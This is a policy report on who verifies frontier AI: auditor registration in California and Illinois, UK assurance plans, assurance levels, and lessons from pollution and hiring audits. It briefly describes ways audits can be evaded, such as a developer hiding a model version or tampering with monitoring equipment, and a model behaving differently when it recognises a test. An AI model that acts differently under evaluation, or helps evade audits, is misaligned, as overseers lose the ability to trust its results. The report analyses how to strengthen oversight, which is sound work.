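The act only requires the agency to have its criteria and procedures for IVOs ready by January 2028, so the first IVO could come later. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California Senate news article on the legislature's website, instead says the state will be certifying IVOs by that date.

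Clients will learn little about an auditor's quality from its registration. An applicant has to describe its methods, but the act does not require the agency to examine them before issuing a number, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. An IVO has to show more, because the agency must consider whether the organization can assess risks, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control.

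AB 1405 is stricter about conduct. A registered auditor may not judge its own work, so a consultancy that designed Orrin's reporting procedure could not audit it. The auditor may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the matter at Orrin in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with Orrin until the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait another year.

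Both laws let the audited company pay its auditor. Under AB 1405, "reasonable compensation" is not in itself a conflict of interest. SB 813 lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses but forbids any fee that depends on the result.

Every audit report must also suggest, where appropriate, how to fix each deficiency. If Orrin then hired the auditor to build the fixes, the auditor could not audit them the following year. An auditor would have to choose between being paid to audit and being paid to build fixes, at least for the same part of Orrin's business.

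Licensed accountants have a separate way to meet the reporting and independence rules. They follow their profession's existing standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates violations. This should help large accounting firms enter the market quickly. These firms are good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but fewer of them will know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

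### What California's laws leave private

Neither law requires anyone to publish an audit report. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the auditee. It must cover the scope, results, deficiencies and limits of the audit, including any access the auditor lacked. Pharmacy chains would find the section on limits very useful, but they will see it only if Orrin shares it.

An IVO's yearly report covers its methods, changes to its governance and relevant changes to its funding. The IVO need not report which companies it assessed or how many did badly. It may redact trade secrets and security matters, but must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

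The register accepts complaints, and an auditor may not punish employees who make them. The agency may investigate a complaint, and it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest removal from the register. It can also refer a violation to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own, but a firm removed from the register could not sell covered audits.

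Brundage and colleagues want a more active supervisor, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. California's agency, like that board, can end an auditor's status. But AB 1405 provides for investigations in response to complaints, and an auditee that has received a lenient report has no reason to complain.

The legal benefit to a verified developer is small. If a customer sues Orrin over harm caused by Tansy, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Orrin can present the audit to the court, but the customer can reply that it did not cover drug advice. The clause depends on the standard the auditor followed, so Orrin might not need an IVO to benefit from it.

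The first draft of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against liability, and a later draft would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped both provisions. Either would have helped developers use a lenient auditor's certificate to defend against injured customers' claims. Dropping them removed one reason to seek a lenient auditor, but also one of the main reasons to hire any auditor.

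Hadfield's scheme requires companies to buy services from a licensed regulator. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing a model in California, so demand for state-licensed verifiers will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois created some of that demand with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The state was the third to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note for the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that it was the first to require these developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit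 duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois duty applies to "large frontier developers". MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up like Orrin would be exempt. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the Illinois rule, though it would be a stronger one if the state extended the duty to small companies.

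A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) notes that it must also put the framework into practice and comply with it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must address:

- the assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks;
- cybersecurity and internal governance;
- evaluations by third parties;
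- risks from the developer's own internal use of its models.

The developer must also issue a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents.

Much of the auditor's job will therefore be to compare a developer's conduct with a document the developer wrote. An auditor could quickly find a breach if the developer promised that two outside laboratories would test each model for biological risks before release, but almost any review would satisfy a promise that "appropriate experts" will review each model. Audits may therefore give developers a reason to promise less. The list of required subjects limits how far they can go. A framework that omitted cybersecurity would break the law, though one with only a vague paragraph on it might not.

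Even so, the audit is a substantial change. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move away from relying solely on developers' own documents and reports. Under a law that requires only transparency, outsiders can read what a company promises but have little means of checking whether it keeps those promises.

Illinois took much of the act from California's and New York's frontier AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues find that those two laws fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. Audits in Illinois will probably have the same gaps, so a developer could get a clean report even if its chatbot harmed lonely users.

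LegiScan's summary also lists requirements on access, reporting, record-keeping and the publication of audit results. A legal right of access would protect auditors from the pressure METR faces, though a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. If the published results named the auditor and described the failures, outsiders could notice when a developer changed auditors straight after a bad result.

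The Illinois duty starts a year before California's register has to open. It is unclear whether an auditor doing only Illinois audits would need to register in California once the register opens. AB 1405 defines a covered audit by reference to "state law" without naming the state, but applicants would list only the California laws they audit under. If the agency reads the definition narrowly, California's rules on auditors could fail to cover the best market for frontier audits, even when the audited company has its offices in San Francisco.

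### Counting Britain's assurance firms

Britain has no comparable audit duty for frontier developers. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government treats assurance as an industry to encourage, as well as a way to make AI trustworthy. It estimates that the British market has more than 524 companies, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it.

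The count comes from *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, a market study that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in November 2024. OECD's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2025) lists the study's methods as a large industry survey, expert interviews, focus groups with the public and an economic analysis.

Of the 524 firms, 84 are specialists and account for about £360 million of the value added, according to *What is AI assurance*, an explainer from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. The other 440 account for roughly £650 million and presumably include consultancies and software companies that sell assurance among other things. The roadmap also cites 161 "UK-based assurance firms" from the same study without reconciling that figure with the 524. The firms not included in the 161 may have their headquarters abroad.

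None of these numbers is a count of independent auditors. The roadmap says that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. A company that sells customers a dashboard for monitoring their own chatbots counts as an assurance provider under the government's definition, even though it doesn't check anyone's claims.

The forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) relayed the government's estimate that the market could exceed £6.5 billion within a decade. Ten months later the roadmap gave a figure of £18.8 billion by 2035. The first figure implies annual growth of about 20% and the second about 30%. Both depend on various barriers disappearing. A forecast that almost triples in ten months is a poor basis for investment, though the estimate of the market's present size looks far more credible than BotSmart's figures for China.

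### Why Britain starts with people

The roadmap names four barriers to a good market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. On quality, it cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A client could therefore unknowingly buy a tool that makes its AI system worse.

The government found that secrecy is only one reason auditors struggle to get the access they need. Some clients keep such poor records of their systems that they have trouble providing what an auditor needs. Others risk sharing too much, which creates security and privacy problems. In its roadmap, the government proposes to set out what each kind of audit requires, from a few documents to the inner workings of the model, so that both sides know what to expect before they sign a contract.

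Secure enclaves may also help. These are protected areas of a computer where an evaluator can run tests without the evaluator or the developer revealing secrets to the other. Anthropic, the charity OpenMined and Britain's AI Security Institute have piloted them, but Brundage and colleagues note that the pilot used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The roadmap concentrates on recognising good work and compares three ways to do it. Conflicts of interest are not among the four barriers, and the roadmap makes no proposal on who should choose or pay the auditor.

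Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a particular test for bias. The UK government judged this premature because assurance firms often combine methods to suit the client, the relevant standards are new, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It could also discourage a firm from improving its method, since the certificate would cover only the old version. In IT security, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't take part because of the cost.

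Accreditation would recognise whole firms as competent, but it needs standards to assess them against, and these are still few and narrow. Assurance services also vary so much that a general test of an "AI assurance firm" would be hard to write.

That left professional certification or registration, which recognises individuals. One model is Britain's Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for people who work in cyber security. But the government thought it too early for a regulated profession. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the map of information needs. A certificate or register could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

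The argument against certifying methods is convincing while the methods change every few months. But certifying people has a different weakness, because a certified auditor still works for a firm that wants Orrin's business next year. Unlike a voluntary code of ethics, professional status can counter this pressure if the profession can strike auditors off, because no client can restore the status they would lose.

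*DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, from techUK, announces that the association will lead the consortium's industry advisory group. Its members include assurance firms and companies with their own AI systems. They know what is practical, but they also have an interest in qualifications that their current staff can pass.

### What assurance workers think of certificates

Two months before the roadmap, Groves and colleagues published a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They found support for certification among the people they interviewed, but the interviewees disagreed about who should grant certificates and warned that certificates might not make practice consistent enough to be more effective.

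They were also divided on technical standards. Some wanted standards to clarify what an audit should cover. Others had found that a standard narrows an audit, presumably because a client who has paid for a check against a list sees little reason to pay for more. This is a problem for California, where registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards whenever suitable ones exist.

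Groves and colleagues recommended separate certification tracks, because auditing a bank's credit model takes different knowledge from auditing a social network. They also wanted public and private buyers to use procurement to spread assurance. Their interviewees expected regulation and market forces to drive the profession's growth. As governments leaned toward deregulation in mid-2025, Groves and colleagues advised assurance providers to show clients how assurance supports their business priorities, including revenue.

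That advice is realistic, but an auditor who sells an audit as a way to increase revenue will find it harder to report damaging findings. Fifteen interviews can reveal such disagreements but can't show how common each view is, and many of the interviewees work in the field that would gain from professional status.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The roadmap describes one form of accreditation, for bodies that certify management systems, as feasible in the near term. When the roadmap appeared, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

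To get the certificate, Orrin would need an AI policy, people with defined responsibilities, a process for assessing the risks and effects of its systems, internal audits, and regular management reviews. The certifier looks for evidence that Orrin uses these arrangements. Orrin chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls on the standard's list if it justifies each omission.

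Suppose Orrin finds, through its risk process, that Tansy gives bad drug advice in 2% of difficult cases, and a manager accepts the risk, records the decision and sets a date to review it. The certifier could be satisfied, because the process worked as designed. It would not need to test Tansy or decide whether 2% is acceptable for a product that sick people use. A pharmacy chain should therefore ask for test results as well as the certificate's scope.

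### One safety claim at four levels of assurance

A certificate or the word "audit" doesn't show how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. Suppose Orrin has grown into a frontier developer and claims that no version of Tansy in use will help anyone plan a poisoning.

At **AAL-1**, a small team spends a few weeks testing several versions of Tansy through a programming interface, with the content filters on and off. The team also runs private tests, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. It might conclude that it found no version that reliably helps with poisoning. But it takes Orrin's word that these are all the versions in use. If Orrin has built a version with weaker filters for a hospital, the auditor may never hear of it. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness, in which a true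 finding about one system misleads people about the company.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor has months to rerun a sample of Orrin's own tests, remove all safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and examine past incidents and release decisions. It also checks that the model under test matches the one customers use. This could reveal that Orrin published only its best results, or that staff skipped a review before a release. The auditor could still miss the hospital version if that version fell outside the sample or Orrin deliberately hid it.

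At **AAL-3**, the audit covers everything Orrin does. The auditors stay for years, see the models' inner workings and training data, and can interview anyone relevant. Orrin's records of computing use help them spot a major training run that nobody has mentioned. They would very probably find the hospital version. They would still rely on their monitoring equipment, so a company that tampered with it skilfully enough might fool them.

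At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that Orrin may be trying to cheat. Several teams, none of them chosen by Orrin, work separately, inspect data centres at short notice and test hardware for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for revealing undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where even a small hidden system could matter.

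| Level | Rough cost | Readiness as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed significant investment soon after publication when they gave dates for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They place some recent outside assessments at AAL-1.

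AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the auditee pay for the audit. An IVO that takes Orrin's money, as California allows, could not provide an AAL-3 audit however much access it had. Illinois requires the developer to hire its own auditor, so a yearly audit there seems likely to reach AAL-2 at best. Public reports should state the level, because a reader who sees "independent audit" may assume an AAL-3 inspection when the auditor did AAL-1 work.

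### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation that is closer to METR's work than to a compliance audit. The commitment applies to models that may pose systemic risks. Signatories can skip the evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through it, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but it means that a shortage of testers weakens the commitment just when more models need testing.

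The code covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws do. Brundage and colleagues find that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence.

At the federal level, the United States has only an accord on "super intelligence" that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and the Associated Press described it as a commitment to "self-police". A company that dislikes the findings of its auditor under the accord can dismiss the auditor without breaking any law. From 2028, however, the Illinois act will still require the large frontier developers it covers to hire an auditor.

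## Who should choose and pay the auditor: evidence from pollution and hiring audits

The Illinois act, like most other arrangements so far, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The case against this rests on incentives, and it would be stronger with measurements of what happens when someone else chooses and pays. There are no such measurements for frontier AI yet, but there are some from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India. New York City's law on hiring software shows what happens when a law requires audits but lets employers decide whether they need one.

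### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look respectable on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and recertification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for filing inaccurate reports.

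Low prices suggest that many auditors skipped the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly ₹40,000 (about $800 at the time). Plants that reported a price paid ₹24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as ₹10,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The other half kept the old system. The new terms had four parts:

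- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat ₹45,000, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned ₹52,500 per audit, the next quarter ₹40,000 and the least accurate quarter ₹35,000.

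Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented figures apparently chose ones low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

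Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported fewer passes where the new terms applied, so better auditors in the treated group can't explain the result.

The treated plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

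The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour mainly when honest reports exposed them to a serious penalty.

### Why Gujarat does not settle who should pay

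This experiment doesn't prove that having somebody other than the auditee pay auditors is enough to make them tell the truth, because every treated plant got other changes at the same time. The auditor's fee nearly doubled, the plant could no longer dismiss the auditor, and a second team might repeat the readings. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take samples. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

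The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling during the first year. The timing suggests that the pay had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is more tentative evidence that audit firms began to report more accurately on old-system plants after a recent surprise re-check at one of them. If both effects are real, checking the auditor's work may matter as much as changing who pays for it. California's new register of auditors does not provide for routine re-checks.

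Under the old system, auditors were rotated, had professional qualifications and could lose their licences, yet more than a quarter of their readings were false passes. Those safeguards alone are therefore unlikely to do much in an AI audit scheme.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package costs about $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

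### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the highest rate for any group. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination cases often use the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem.

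The law sets the formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors have to work out for themselves how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only those 18 did. Nobody outside the companies can tell which is closer to the truth, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report is not evidence of a violation.

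Employers have a lot of room to decide whether the law covers them. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the hiring decision, so an employer whose human managers play that role can properly treat itself as exempt. A manager who approves nearly all of the software's rankings may not really be deciding anything, but a job applicant has no way to find out.

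This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have concluded that the law didn't cover them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good ratios and 40 get bad ones. If employers publish 55 of the good results and three of the bad ones, about 95% of the published audits look good, compared with 60% of all the audits commissioned.

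Employers have little to gain from publishing a bad result. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance doesn't require them to act on an audit's findings. But since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has expressly allowed claims over unintended discriminatory effects, so a published ratio of 0.6 might help a rejected applicant sue.

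Even the published audits are of limited use to applicants. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 audits from 44 reports by early November 2024, and they describe extensive difficulty finding the documents and extracting information.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that in a review of 32 companies, the department found one case of possible non-compliance and the state's auditors found 17. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints did not make up for this. DLA Piper (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls went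 to the wrong place.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has also become more ambitious under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases, as well as the department's plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. It is too early to know how much of this effort will go into overseeing hiring tools.

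These studies show that the choice of auditor matters little when the auditee can decide not to have an audit. A law that covers every developer above a revenue threshold, as the Illinois act does, gives developers much less freedom to avoid one. None of the studies re-measured the tools, so they can't show whether New York's auditors are more honest than Gujarat's were.

### Seven remedies for AI

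Each of the main proposals for AI deals with only some of the conflicts of interest.

| Remedy | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that picks and pays assessors | Auditee pays | Access dependence; the contributors' shared interest in good results |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Access dependence; pressure from the state |
| Public bodies for the most critical tests | Auditee pays | State control; testers' hopes of a job with a developer |
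| Compulsory liability insurance | The verifier's gain from leniency | Harms above the policy limit, or that nobody can sue over |
| Ban on advising and auditing the same client | Dual role | Auditee pays |
| Cryptographic proof that a test was run | False reports about which model or test was run | The developer's influence over which tests to run |
| Re-testing of samples | The profit in a false report | Blind spots that auditor and re-tester share |

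A plan in Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. By its estimate, companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Even the smallest of these contributions could pay for several AAL-2 audits.

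Voluntary contributions are the plan's weak point. A developer that dislikes the fund's assessors can stop paying, and the fund's managers will know that. The contributors also share an interest in the public believing that AI is safe, even when they otherwise compete. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants couldn't influence it by withholding money. A compulsory levy, spent by a body that the developers don't control, would be closer to what the experiment tested.

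Assigning auditors at random works best when they are roughly interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A regulator of frontier AI might find only five organisations able to test a model for biological risks. If two of them advise the developer and a third has just hired from it, only two are left to draw from.

Changing auditors every year would also waste a lot of effort, since each new auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in such cases. Assignment also gives the regulator power over the auditor's income. If the CAC assigned a tester to each Chinese chatbot, developers could no longer choose their own, but the testers would have a strong incentive to concentrate on political content.

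*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audit systems in nine industry settings, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify and information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave governance audits, security audits and tests that use only a model's ordinary interface mainly to private firms under public oversight.

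This makes most sense for something like a pathogen test, which may require classified knowledge and access to a model without its safeguards. But the comparison only shows who audits these industries, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Governments, like METR, would have to compete with AI companies' pay. Stein and colleagues agree with Brundage and colleagues more than the phrase "public versus private" suggests.

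LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that most schemes for licensed private verifiers let the developer choose and pay the verifier. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, and to a pilot scheme in Connecticut. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers also compete for customers, but an insurer that charges too little to cover a dangerous model has to pay the claims.

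According to Tech Policy Press, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

Boilers usually explode one at a time, however, whereas an AI disaster could cost far more than any insurer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $2 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million a year, so it has a financial reason to spend only about a fiftieth of what prevention would be worth to society. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms such as Tansy's drug errors better than catastrophes. Even for moderate harms, insurance depends on courts holding developers liable and on policies covering AI.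 Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. American law has since restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Accountancy has enough firms to divide advising and auditing between them, but AI safety does not. If only three organisations understand a certain kind of safeguard, a ban on advising and auditing the same client would force each to choose between helping a developer repair it and checking the repair. Some models might end up with worse safeguards as a result.

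That drawback seems worth accepting for formal audits, where outsiders rely on the finding, but less so for informal research. A ban also doesn't affect conflicts of interest in the fee itself, such as a Chinese filing agent's offer of a refund.

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an opinion piece by a scholar at Tsinghua University, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can let outsiders check such claims without seeing the model's weights or data. In outline, Orrin would publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters Tansy's weights. After a test, Orrin would supply a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the recorded answers.

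Orrin could then not invent results for a test it never ran, as some of Gujarat's auditors seem to have done. It also could not secretly test a safer model than the one it named. If the rules also required a record of every run, a Chinese developer could no longer draw ten samples for its filing test and submit only the best.

But a valid proof that Tansy passed an irrelevant test is worth very little. Dong concedes that the benchmarks, tools and rules are far from settled, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The method may be most useful between rivals such as the United States and China, because neither would have to trust the other's laboratories, though they would still have to agree on the test.

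Random re-checks are perhaps the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy. They can work even if the developer still pays the auditor, as long as someone else pays the re-tester and a false report has consequences. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund analysis of audit quality, which could include re-tests. If each audit had a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsified ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them re-checked. The chance would be only 20% for a single falsified audit, so the penalty would have to be large.

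### Where the analogy weakens

In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, so a large, repeated gap between their readings was good evidence against the auditor. Suppose Orrin's auditor reports that Tansy gives dangerous advice in 1% of difficult cases, and a re-tester finds 6%. The auditor could have been lenient, but the re-tester could also have asked harder questions, worked longer to get around the safeguards or tested a later version. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the scoring rule alone can change a result.

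Pollution also varies from day to day, so the experiment averaged many readings before adjusting anyone's pay. If honest differences between an auditor and a re-checker have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* independent differences has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. The average bias under Gujarat's old system was 0.30 standard deviations. If *σ* is 1 on the same scale, the average of 50 re-checks has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is small enough to detect that bias. With only four re-checks, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the bias is hard to distinguish from chance. An auditor with four frontier developers as clients would need many years of re-checks before anyone could fairly cut its pay, even if everyone agreed on the measure.

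The re-checkers in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited this class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for that work. In AI, most people able to re-test a frontier model belong to the same small group that audits such models. They may be lenient with a colleague who could re-test their work next year, or harsh with a competitor.

Gujarat's regulator also had numerical pollution limits and could cut off a factory's electricity. No law sets a comparable limit for most dangerous abilities of AI models, so an honest report of such an ability may have as little effect as an honest reading from a plant slightly over its limit.

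The analogy is stronger for audits of conduct than for tests of ability. Orrin's logs show whether a pharmacist reviewed every overdose conversation within the hour, so two competent auditors who read them should agree. Much of the work under the Illinois act will be of this kind. Assigning auditors, paying them centrally and re-checking their work are most likely to succeed for such audits. Illinois has too few large developers for a randomised trial, but certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which is open to companies of every size, might have enough clients for one.
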